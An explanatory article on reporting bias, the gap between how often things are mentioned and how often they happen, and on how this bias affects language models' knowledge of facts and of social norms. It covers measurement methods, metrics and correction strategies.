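# Correcting reporting bias when machines learn facts and social norms from text

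## Why text misstates what usually happens

Reporting bias is the gap between how often people mention something and how often it happens or is true. People write a great deal about murder and very little about breathing, and they are more likely to mention that a colleague was late than that the colleague was on time. This does human readers little harm because they already know that everybody breathes. It is a bigger problem for computer systems that learn about the world mainly from text, including the language models behind chatbots. A system that assumes events happen as often as they are mentioned will overestimate how common rare or shocking events are and underestimate how common routine ones are.

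The term "reporting bias" comes from knowledge extraction, which mines large collections of text for common-sense knowledge. Researchers typically assumed that the more often a claim appears, the likelier it is to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) showed in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that this assumption can fail. One of their examples was Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims. In an illustration from Rudinger's lecture slides *Bias in Text* (2017), Knext derives the claim that a person may have hands from a sentence about a man putting his hands in his pockets. Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse, so frequency favored the true claim. But frequency was a poor guide to anatomy. Knext extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim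 that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

### Mentions and occurrences

A short formula shows what goes wrong. Let f be the real-world frequency of an event, meaning how often it happens whether or not anyone writes about it. Let m be its mention rate, the average number of mentions per occurrence in a given body of text. The expected number of mentions, n, is then

n = f × m

and for two events A and B

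n(A) / n(B) = [f(A) / f(B)] × [m(A) / m(B)]

The ratio in the text matches the ratio in the world only if the two mention rates are equal. Collecting ten times as much text of the same kind multiplies both mention rates by ten, so it does not change the error. The formula also works for properties, with f as the share of people or things that have the property.

Gordon and Van Durme took phrase counts from a Google dataset covering about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Some of their pairs, with the ratios worked out:

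| More often mentioned | Less often mentioned | Ratio in text | In the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "his/her/my/your eye(s)": 18,455,030 | the same with "spleen": 47,216 | 391 to 1 | Nearly everyone has both |
| "was late": 368,922 | "was on time": 23,997 | 15 to 1 | Not measured |
| "won the race": 66,011 | "lost the race": 10,430 | 6 to 1 | Most races have at least as many losers as winners |
| "inhaled": 984,613 | "exhaled": 168,985 | 6 to 1 | Each breath includes both |
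| "murdered": 2,843,529 | "breathed": 725,034 | 4 to 1 | Breathing is constant, murder rare |

Eyes and spleens make the cleanest comparison because nearly everyone has both, so almost all of the 391 to 1 ratio comes from how often people mention them. Inhaling and exhaling are a less clean comparison because people also inhale smoke and medicines, which gives "inhaled" some extra uses.

Counts of lateness bear on social norms but need careful interpretation. The phrase count for "was late" includes late trains and "it was late" as well as late people. Knext's extractions, which concern only persons, are even more lopsided (31,168 late, 14 on time), but Gordon and Van Durme warn that Knext's filtering of claims adds its own distortion. Neither source measures how often people are in fact late, and without that rate the formula has too many unknowns to solve. The phrase counts fit different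 rates equally well. If people are on time nine times out of ten, a late arrival must be about 138 times as likely to be mentioned as a punctual one. If they are on time only half the time, it must be about 15 times as likely.

A reference measurement would decide between them. This is an estimate of the real-world frequency obtained independently of the text. Without one, we need some idea of the mention rates. Rudinger describes the task as inferring an unseen world from visible text, which requires some account of how people choose what to say.

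### Why people leave the ordinary out

Gordon and Van Durme give two causes, one of which is informativeness. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation cooperate by following tacit rules, or maxims. His maxim of quantity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out, is to make your contribution as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Rudinger's example is someone who answers "What are you doing?" with "Breathing, and occasionally blinking," which is true but useless. Speakers leave out general knowledge of the world that they assume the listener shares, and a machine reading the conversation lacks that knowledge.

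The other cause is that people write about what interests them, regardless of how common it is. Winning is more fun to write about than losing. Even for the Academy Awards, where a nomination is already an honor, "won the academy award" appears 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" only 4,551 times. Plane crashes also get far more coverage than their frequency warrants.

The two causes can have opposite effects, and the hypotheses that Gordon and Van Durme draw from them are mostly about which is stronger. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence. They mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg, but hardly ever a yellow pencil or a man with two. But people will state even an expected fact if they care about it. A description of a stranger may well include brown hair, though it is common. "Brown hair" appears more often than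 "red hair" (594,997 times to 382,989), and the bias shows only when these counts are compared with how few people have red hair. People also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, like a scratch on the left bicep. So rarity alone does not predict mention, and a correction that simply lowered the estimated frequency of everything surprising would get hair color wrong.

Mention rates also vary with genre, since sports pages and business papers over-report different things. Some facts are rarely stated anywhere because people know them before they learn to talk, for example that a solid object persists and cannot be in two places at once. Gordon and Van Durme offered all of this as untested hypotheses, with examples. They acknowledged that a full model of the bias would need real-world frequencies that nobody had.

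Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested part of this account on image captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. Drawing on Grice, they predicted that caption writers would leave out counts, negations, spatial relations, and what comes before or after. For example, someone might caption a photo "at the game today!" without counting the 37 people standing behind the field. The researchers searched LAION, a collection of some two billion captioned web images, for keywords that signal such details, and checked samples by hand. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions expressed a spatial relation visible in the picture, and 1.7% a count. Captions written by language models had similar but smaller gaps. These results suggest that neither dataset size nor machine authorship removes the bias, though they concern facts rather than norms.

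### Two kinds of norm

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, what people in a group usually do, from injunctive norms, what they approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of, but they can differ. In one experiment, the psychologists either littered or cleaned the floor of a hospital parking garage, left a handbill on every windshield, and watched 139 visitors return to their cars. 41% of visitors dropped the handbill when the floor was littered, compared with 11% when it was clean. Society disapproved of littering equally in both cases, but the evidence of what other people do differed. A 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, summarized in FORRT's textbook chapter *Social Norms*, again found that the state of the surroundings affected littering.

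Reporting bias directly distorts estimates of a descriptive norm, because the norm is how often people do something. If writers are more likely to mention a late arrival than a punctual one, anyone who counts stories will conclude that people are late more often than they are.

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) signaled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days, asking each time whether they had committed, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Participants reported committing and receiving more moral acts than immoral ones, but among the acts they heard about, immoral ones were more than twice as common. Reporting bias would produce this difference between experience and hearsay, though people may also flatter themselves about their own deeds.

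Repeated questions about morality can also inflate self-reports of this sort, as Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) point out in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. Ordinary talk contains much less explicit material about right and wrong than one might expect. Their survey participants guessed that about a fifth of their conversations touched on morality, but the researchers found moral content in 4.7% of 50,961 recorded snippets of other people's daily talk and 2.2% of Facebook posts.

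People talk about unusually good behavior as well as bad. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, which collected 5,284 instances of gossip, found 35.9% negative, 32.6% positive and 31.5% neutral. In *Gossiping About Deviance* (2017), pairs of students watched a short video of campus life. Those who saw someone drop litter, or clean it up, were keener to gossip about the video than those who saw neither. So text seems to leave out ordinary behavior, such as arriving at a meeting on time, more than it leaves out good behavior.

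Text is better evidence of injunctive norms. Baumeister, Zhang and Vohs (2004), in *Gossip as Cultural Learning*, argue that stories of violations teach rules better than stories of compliance do. An account of someone breaking a law shows the law's point, but the law may never come up in an account of someone obeying it. The teller often adds a judgment too. "He was late again and the whole team was furious" is good evidence of what people think of lateness, though it is misleading about how often people are late. The students who saw littering or cleaning up likewise reported a better understanding of campus norms than the others.

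Stories about people breaking a rule do not always show what the rule is. "He was late," with no comment, does not indicate that people should be on time, and a rule that almost nobody breaks will presumably generate few stories of any kind. But some stories do include disapproval, so a crude remedy such as deleting most stories about lateness could correct the descriptive norm (how often people are late) while removing evidence for the injunctive norm (that people should be on time).

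### What a language model takes from text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the words so far. In training, a program shows it a passage up to some point, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the network's numbers to make that word a little more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text makes the network good at matching the frequencies of text, which are n in the formula, not f. Training has three stages. Pretraining uses general text and most of the data. Midtraining uses a smaller, selected mix, and post-training uses examples of desired behavior, such as good answers to users' questions. The text in each stage has its own mention rates, so developers can reduce or add to the bias at any stage.

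A model trained to match text frequencies need not repeat every distortion, because its predictions depend on context. "Green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of books, yet a model may still learn from other passages what color bananas typically are. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that the largest models of that time had begun to overcome the bias in judgments of typical color, while smaller ones had amplified it. The bias looked harder to overcome for events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that impossible events are nearly absent from text, so models correctly give them low probability, but likely events are under-represented and unlikely ones over-represented, which makes those two hard to tell apart.

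The best evidence on norms concerns injunctive norms, or what people approve of. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate behaviors are in various settings, such as laughing at a job interview, from 0 to 9. They then asked models to predict the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behavior and setting. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings, and three later models each beat at least 96% of participants. The comparison favors the models somewhat, because they were asked to guess the average while people gave only their own ratings. Some predictions were also far off, such as GPT-4.5's 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43 on average. Still, models evidently learn injunctive norms from text rather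 well. The study did not test whether the same models can predict how often people read in church.

### Where a correction can act

A correction can change the data, the weight each piece of data gets in training, or the trained model's output.

Changing the data means finding or making material that reports ordinary facts and events more often. Video records people blinking whether or not anyone finds it interesting, and annotators will say that bananas are yellow if asked. Existing text can also contain more information about what is ordinary than word counts capture, for instance in sentences that presuppose what everyone expects. Or developers can have a language model write new text that includes ordinary events, such as people arriving on time.

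Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training without removing any. If 90% of arrivals are punctual according to reliable records, but only 6% of those described in the text are, the training program can give punctual examples more weight and late ones less until the proportions match. This works only if such records are available and punctual arrivals can be recognized even when the text doesn't describe them as punctual.

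Calibration adjusts the finished model's estimates to match known frequencies, without changing the text or the training. It probably takes the least work of the three, but it corrects only the quantities that someone thought to measure. A calibrated model may give the right percentage when a user asks how often people are late, but still write stories in which everyone is late.

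## Measuring the distortion before correcting it

Anyone planning a correction should first decide which quantity the model should get right, then find a reference measurement of that quantity and test the uncorrected model against it. The test may show little to correct. Models have changed a lot since researchers first looked for reporting bias in them, and some of the errors have shrunk.

### Frequency, typicality and approval

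Frequency, approval and typicality (what people regard as the normal case) are easy to confuse, but each needs its own kind of reference. Typicality can differ from frequency. Most of the world's bananas may well be green, since plantations and cargo ships are full of green ones, but people still call yellow the typical color.

| Quantity | Example | Suitable reference | How the reference errs |
|---|---|---|---|
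| Frequency | What share of 16-year-olds have ever used marijuana? | Official surveys and records, including time-use surveys for daily activities | People forget or hide what they did, samples vary by chance, and records cover only what an agency logs (arrests, say, and not crimes) |
| Typicality | What color are most bananas? | Judgments from many people | Some items are ambiguous, and people draw the line between colors in different places |
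| Approval | How appropriate is it to laugh at a job interview? | Ratings from members of the group in question | Raters may picture different situations, and volunteers may not represent the group |

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses a prompt that labels a rule of thumb a "descriptive cultural norm" and then has the model estimate what portion of people agree with it. The label can mislead, because the answer is an estimate of how many people approve of the rule, not how many follow it. The answer options also jump from "5%-25%" to "50%" and then to "75%-90%", so none of them fits an estimate of 35%.

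### References taken from text

An easy mistake is to take the reference from text, which has the bias that the test is meant to reveal. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether the language models of the time could predict the colors of things. They collected Wikipedia sentences in which a color word modifies a noun, hid the color and had the models predict it. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the color in the sentence, so the best prediction for a banana was green. Further training on 1.17 million of these sentences raised the accuracy of the larger version of BERT, an early model from Google, from 56% to 70%, but this shows only that BERT had become better at matching Wikipedia. Shwartz and Choi acknowledged that their "truth" leaned toward the unusual and included oddities such as a blue cat.

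For actions, they did look outside the text, using published statistics to estimate how often a person does or undergoes each of 20 things in a lifetime, from thinking and breathing to being murdered. They then compared these proportions with the models' scores. In 2020, the models were making the bias worse. All three were further from the real proportions than simple counts of web phrases were, mostly because they overestimated very rare events.

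Reference figures that don't come from text also need checking. Thinking makes up more than half of Shwartz and Choi's real-world total, at 50,000 thoughts a day, and that figure comes from a website called Subliminal Pro. Their figure for lifetime arrests per person, 0.03, is the FBI's rate for a single year, which would add up to about 2.5 over a lifetime. These problems are too small to explain the models' errors. RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, gave being arrested almost 10% of its total score, while the true share is around one in a billion even with the corrected lifetime figure.

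### Why larger models did better on color

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* compared models with human judgments from a dataset called CoDa, in which people judged how strongly each of 11 colors goes with each of 521 objects. The researchers gave each model an unfinished sentence for each object, such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", and recorded the probability it assigned to each color as the next word. As a baseline, they counted phrases such as "green banana" in Google Books. The table shows how often each method's top color matched people's when the models had first been shown five solved examples. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.

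| Method | All 521 objects | 198 objects with one typical color |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 36% | 44% |
| PaLM (Google), 8 billion parameters | 44% | 53% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58% | 73% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 65% | 81% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), about 175 billion | 63% | 82% |

The last column matters most, because these are the colors everyone takes for granted. The largest PaLM's score of 81% probably understates what it had learned. The researchers looked at ten of its errors and found only one clear mistake, calling picnic baskets red. In most of the others, the reference answer was debatable, such as brown rather than black for scorpions.

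Scale may have helped because larger models are more sensitive to words like "most." When the researchers replaced "most" with "some" in the prompt, without solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 56% to 27%, and with "no" it fell to 14%. So GPT-3 seems to have distinguished what most bananas are like from what people say about some of them. Alternatively, larger models may memorize longer passages that state the typical color outright. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they had counted only phrases of two or three words, and in Google Books rather than the models' training text.

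Under either explanation, the text contained the information, but small models failed to extract it. That is plausible for colors, since somebody has written that bananas are yellow. It is less plausible for how often people arrive late at meetings, which hardly anyone writes down, so scale will probably help less there.

### How well models predict approval

For norms, the strongest baseline comes from Strimling and colleagues, whose models predicted Americans' average approval ratings better than almost any individual American did. They crossed 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, some familiar and some odd, like doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. Each participant rated 50 scenarios, so each average is based on about 40 people's ratings. The researchers asked each model for every prediction five times and averaged the answers. They then calculated each model's mean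 absolute error, which is the average gap between its predictions and the average ratings, and did the same for each participant's own ratings.

The models could answer in decimals but the people only in whole numbers, so the researchers also tried rounding the models' answers, which made little difference.

| Model | Mean error, in points on the 0–9 scale | Mean error, rounded | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, rounded |
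|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The models tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than people did, and mumbling at the movies 2 to 3 points less acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films may often show romance in movie theaters and leave out the annoyance to everyone else, which would be a reporting bias affecting approval. Because the errors overlap, averaging several models or using one to check another will leave many of them uncorrected.

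Any correction for approval has to beat these uncorrected models. The room for improvement is smaller than the table suggests, because the human averages are uncertain, with a median standard error of 0.32 points.

Models are much worse at estimating differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5 and three newer models with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For an average scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

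They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, this is reporting bias again. Travelers warn each other about kissing in public but rarely write about where one may read a newspaper. A correction for approval has far more room to improve results here than on the average American's ratings.

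### Estimating how often people do things

Approval is a poor guide to frequency, since many people who approve of exercise don't exercise. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models know frequencies. They drew questions from ten large US datasets, including surveys of health, drug use and household finances, and scored the models from 0 (no better than an uninformed guess) to 100 (indistinguishable from the data). When they asked for probabilities outright, the best model with downloadable weights averaged 41 on questions about people with one given characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions with two to five.

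OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on a subset of the harder questions, but still not well. Giving everyone the overall average, regardless of their characteristics, would have scored 46. Measured against that baseline, all the models would have scored near zero.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The scores also don't show that reporting bias caused the errors, because they measure the size of the errors, not whether the errors skew toward what is newsworthy. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model that predicts approval well can also predict behavior.

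### Following a norm without being told

Rating a scenario is also different from acting in it. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, gave models short scenes in which someone asks for, say, "the mug" when there are several. Someone serving drinks presumably wants a clean mug, and someone washing up wants a dirty one. GPT-4.1 chose the intended object 60% of the time, and 99.6% of the time when the researchers listed the norms. So it could apply the norms but often didn't unless they were listed. The 60% is less damning than it sounds, because only 31% to 65% of human answers, depending on the norm, picked the intended object and nothing else.

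Two studies from late 2026 tested whether models can learn an unfamiliar norm from the behavior of others. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model in a simulated café, shop or similar place where the other agents follow an arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. Nobody states the rule, but a red X appears on anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps, the model has to run errands without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The main difficulty was working out the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule.

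The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and hardly at all from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly treated it as required that agents keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves by other agents that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after it was penalized itself.

That is discouraging for any remedy based on showing models more ordinary compliance. However, NormGym mainly tests what a model infers from a record in its prompt. Training on examples of compliance changes the network itself and might work better.

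Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found almost the opposite problem, too much copying. A small model joins two others that are discussing exam questions. The two models share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its messages follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because." A record of the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rule. It did much better with an added component that studies the record and edits its messages to fit. But when the researchers gave the other models harmless personal habits, this component copied those too, and the versions that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Making the habits use up much of each message didn't help. With a limit of 200 words per message and habits such as opening with a sonnet, both accuracy and rule-following fell steeply.

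In effect, these systems treated what others happened to do as what the group required, which confuses a descriptive norm with an injunctive one. Li and colleagues saw less of this confusion when they added an irrelevant habit to all the other agents in NormGym. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight rules they retested and never mistook the habit for the rule. It may be a stronger model. The feedback is also clearer in NormGym, where the red X appears right after the offending move, while the agents in Wynn and colleagues' debates only reply "No response." Because both studies use invented rules to keep models from relying on what they have read, we can learn little from either about familiar norms such as punctuality.

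### Choosing a metric

Rank correlation measures whether two lists are in the same order, with 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed. It can be high even when the proportions are badly wrong. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) compared how often online news attaches racial descriptors to the words "person," "woman" and "man" with each group's share of the US population. The rank correlation was 0.67, so larger groups tend to get more mentions. But the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was only 0.21. "Black woman" appeared more than three times as often as "white woman," although the United States has far more white women.

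The MARB dataset itself tests models for the same habit. It contains 28,500 sentences about a person, a woman or a man, and variants that add a descriptor, such as "a straight woman." The researchers measured how likely a model rated each addition. Models rated descriptors of race as more likely in sentences about women than in sentences about men, as the news counts would suggest. This shows which descriptors a model predicts people will mention, but not what it would answer if asked how large each group is.

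Metrics can disagree. Suppose an office records the ways its staff turn up for meetings, and three models estimate the share of each.

| | On time | Early | Late | Absent | Rank correlation | Total difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | | | |
| Model A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.0 | 60 points | 0.21 |
| Model B | 70% | 20% | 4% | 6% | 0.8 | 8 points | 0.03 |
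| Model C | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% | 1.0 | 4 points | infinite |

The total difference (also called L1 distance) adds up the gaps between the model's shares and the recorded ones. Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence multiplies each recorded share p by the logarithm of its ratio to the model's share q, and adds up the results:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Model A ranks the outcomes correctly but gives lateness two and a half times its true probability and absence five times. Reporting bias produces exactly this kind of error, and rank correlation can't detect it. Model C has the smallest total difference, but it gives absence zero probability, which makes its KL divergence infinite. Shwartz and Choi used KL divergence for their 20 actions and got 2.94 for phrase counts and 3.08 to 3.77 for the models they tested. Plečko and colleagues preferred the total difference because KL divergence is so sensitive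 to rare events. That sensitivity is useful when ruling out a rare event would be a serious error, but otherwise it is a drawback.

A raw distance is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Plečko and colleagues divide the model's distance by that of a simple guess, such as equal shares for every answer, and subtract the result from 1. In the office example, equal shares would be 90 points off, so Model A would score 1 − 60/90, or 33 out of 100. They also resample the survey data to see how much the reference could vary by chance, and give a score of 100 to any model within that range.

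For approval, both correlation and average error are worth reporting. GPT-5's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in Strimling and colleagues' ratings, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5, but its average error was larger. GPT-5 was slightly better at predicting which scenarios people rate higher, but worse at predicting the level of the ratings. Errors in level are much easier to fix by adjusting the output.

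### What a fair test needs

A corrected model should be tested on items that played no part in the correction. Holding out whole behaviors is safer than holding out random scenarios, because a model that has seen the ratings for reading in class can use them to predict the ratings for reading in church. Much of an improvement can disappear on new items. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of NormGym's rules, it improved on the training exercises, but its success rate on unseen rules of the same type rose only from 0% to 13.7% with the best method.

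The test also needs a comparison model trained on an equal amount of uncorrected data. Suppose a model's estimates of lateness improve after developers train it on a million words about ordinary office days. The improvement may come from the ordinary events, or just from training on more text about offices. To find out, the developers can train a second copy for the same number of steps on a million words of office stories with the usual excess of lateness, and compare the two. Shwartz and Choi's color experiment had no such control, so even if Wikipedia were a perfect reference, we couldn't tell how much of BERT's improvement came from learning about colors and how much from practice at filling in color words.

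Both models should get equally good prompts. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the largest PaLM's color accuracy from 43% to 65% without any training, and rewording the question raised or lowered GPT-3's by about six points. RoBERTa's accuracy was 38% with the best of ten prompts for each object, but 7% with one fixed prompt. A correction that involves retraining should do better than a good prompt, which takes very little work.

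Some test items should be cases where the unusual answer is correct, such as a railroad line on which most trains run late. Otherwise a model that always answers "on time" will score very well.

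## Finding unstated expectations in the text itself

The easiest correction needs no new data. People often show what they take for granted while talking about something else, and a program can search existing text for the kinds of sentences that do this. For example, the complaint "both my legs hurt" is about pain, but the word "both" implies that the speaker has two legs.

### Four kinds of revealing sentence

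Gordon and Van Durme list four constructions that support inferences about what is normal.

| Construction | Example | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition (something the speaker expects the listener to accept already) | "Both my legs hurt" | A person normally has two legs |
| Disappointed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" | A dropped glass often breaks |
| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches" | Trees usually have branches |
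| Reference that identifies an individual | "the man I met yesterday" | A person may meet a man |

Here the third sentence is evidence that trees normally have branches, because the writer thought their absence worth mentioning. A simple count would treat it as evidence for branchless trees.

The inferences differ in strength. "The man I met yesterday" shows only that people sometimes meet men. Implicit denials are strong when they contain a negation and weak otherwise: "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils are not always blue, but it doesn't suggest that many are yellow. References to individuals also keep some of the reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme note that "plane that crashed" is far more common than "plane that landed," presumably because landing hardly distinguishes one plane from another.

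All four constructions are evidence of what speakers expect, which is closer to typicality than to frequency. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" shows that people expect crashes to hurt drivers, but not how often they do.

### Turning "but" into a rule

Gordon and Schubert (2011), in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences*, automated the second construction. Their program parses each sentence and looks for eight hand-written patterns with cues such as "but didn't," "yet" and "hoping to." It strips out names and other details, then rewrites the sentence as an if-then rule. For "but" and "yet," it negates the second half. A sentence about a ship that ran out its guns "but did not fire a shot" becomes the rule that if a ship runs out its guns, it may fire a shot.

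Reversal fails when "but" contrasts something good with something bad. "He is very clever but eccentric" would yield the rule that very clever men may not be eccentric. The program therefore looks up both adjectives in a dictionary of positive and negative words, and if one is positive and the other negative, it does not reverse the second half. This check is fragile, because "She was poor but proud" looks like the same sort of contrast, yet Gordon and Schubert give it as an example of reversal. The resulting rule, that a poor woman may not be proud, reflects prejudice at least as much as fact.

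Two judges rated 100 rules from blog stories on whether each was a clear and plausible general claim, from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.55. One of the good rules was that a person who texts a man may get a reply. One of the bad ones was that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations, which was presumably true in one story. The word "may" makes the rules easy to agree with, since they can be true without any claim about how often the outcome follows.

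### Estimating how often people sleep

A year later, in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, Gordon and Schubert tried to extract rough event frequencies. Their main example is "Bob hasn't slept in two days." People say this because two days is an unusually long gap, and they are unlikely to say that Bob hasn't slept in two hours.

The method starts with claims from Knext, such as that a person may eat bread, and filters them twice. The first filter keeps events and drops continuing states, such as having a head, by checking whether the phrase occurs with adverbs like "suddenly," "accidentally" or "repeatedly." The second keeps things people do fairly consistently, such as brushing their teeth, and drops others, such as overcoming adversity. It looks for phrases such as "regularly," "like clockwork" and "every week," and drops a claim that has too few matches.

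For each remaining event, the program searches news, books, blogs and Wikipedia for three families of pattern.

| Family | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit frequency | "his daily bread" | The event happens this often, unless the writer is exaggerating |
| Defied expectation | "Bob hasn't slept in two days" | It normally happens at least this often |
| Last reported | "He walked the dog yesterday" | It happens at most this often |

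The last family works because someone who showers daily wouldn't say "I took a shower last year." Explicit frequencies are the most prone to reporting bias because people tend to state a frequency when it is surprising, as in a report that clashes between students and security forces occurred "almost daily." Phrases like "our weekly meeting" are safer because the speaker takes the frequency for granted.

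The program sorts matches into five buckets: hourly, daily, weekly, monthly and yearly. Each bucket is broad, so "daily" also covers several times a week. Suppose the defied-expectation matches for sleeping came out as follows (the counts are invented):

| Hourly | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 20 | 5 | 8 |

The program starts at hourly and moves to the next bucket if that bucket has at least two-thirds as many matches as the current one. It moves to daily because daily has 90 matches and hourly has 20. It stops there because weekly has 20 matches and would need 60. The eight people who "hadn't slept in years" have no effect. For last-reported matches, the program goes the other way, from yearly to hourly.

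This rule resists occasional exaggerations, but it compares only neighboring buckets. If the counts fell slowly from hourly to yearly, such as 100, 70, 50, 34 and 23, the rule would choose yearly, even though hourly had more than four times as many matches.

Each family now has a preferred bucket, and the program keeps the two with the most matches. If more than one bucket lies between them, it picks the more frequent and in effect treats the other as exaggeration. So if some people say they haven't slept for days and others say years, the answer is days. If the two are closer together, it picks the less frequent, so if people complain that they haven't showered for hours or for days, the answer is also days.

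Two judges rated 200 of the results on the same five-point scale, including the claim that people who drive taxis regularly do so daily or several times a week. Their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning toward agreement and being unsure. A baseline that labeled every event "daily" averaged 3.06 and 3.51 on 100 claims. Part of that gap comes from the regularity filter, because the baseline also had to label events the filter would have dropped. Gordon and Schubert reasonably treat the filter as part of the method, but the comparison doesn't measure how well the buckets work on their own. The filter also discarded a lot of good material, since the judges thought 30 of 100 rejected events could reasonably count as regular.

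The judges rated plausibility, and nobody checked the results against a reference measurement such as a time-use survey. The claims are also conditional. For example, one estimates how often taxi drivers drive taxis but not how many people are taxi drivers, so it cannot by itself show how common taxi driving is in a real population.

### Training a model on the same clues

Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision*, used similar patterns to train a version of BERT. They collected 25 million examples from a news archive and removed the time phrase from each, so "Jack rested for 2 hours before the speech" lost "for 2 hours". They then trained the model on a sample of these to predict the missing unit, from seconds to centuries. They also added indirect clues about duration, because people rarely say how long it takes to open a door unless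 it took something like an hour. Someone who "opened my door during the fire alarm", for example, can't have taken longer than the alarm lasted.

When predicting frequency, BERT was off by 1.68 units on average and the new model by 1.17. Ordinary further training on the same data reduced BERT's error to 1.45, so a little under half of the improvement came from seeing more text about time. Without the indirect clues, the new model's error was 1.28. The gain was much smaller on a separate question-answering test, where the share of frequency questions answered exactly right rose from 43.3% to 45.1%.

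The test of units also took its answers from news text, using the same patterns. To reduce the risk of rewarding newsworthy answers, human annotators kept only the 300 of 1,774 events whose stated unit seemed among the most likely. *AcTED* (2024) instead estimates durations by majority vote. This assumes that mentions of an event cluster around its typical duration, which is more likely to be true of playing music than of opening doors.

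### Apologies, complaints and shame

All the results so far concern facts, but the same reasoning applies to norms. The apology "Sorry I'm late" makes sense only if people are supposed to be on time. The complaint "He didn't even say hello" implies that people should greet each other, and the excuse "I would have called, but my phone died" implies that the speaker was supposed to call. A program could extract norms by reversing such sentences, much as Gordon and Schubert reversed sentences with "but." It would first need to discard formulas like "sorry for your loss," where nobody has broken a rule.

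Like stories of violations, these sentences are better evidence of injunctive norms than of descriptive ones, but people infer both from them. Schaumberg and Skowronek (2022), in *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, showed 190 participants a fictional employee's reaction to their own behavior at work, such as challenging a supervisor in a meeting. When the employee looked ashamed rather than neutral, the average rating of the company's disapproval rose from 1.84 to 3.40 on a five-point scale. The average rating of how uncommon the behavior was there rose almost as much, from 1.87 to 3.31. Anger had nearly the same effect. Because the companies were invented, the experiment can't show whether the inference about frequency is usually right. Applying that inference to lateness would at least counteract the usual bias, though by an unknown amount.

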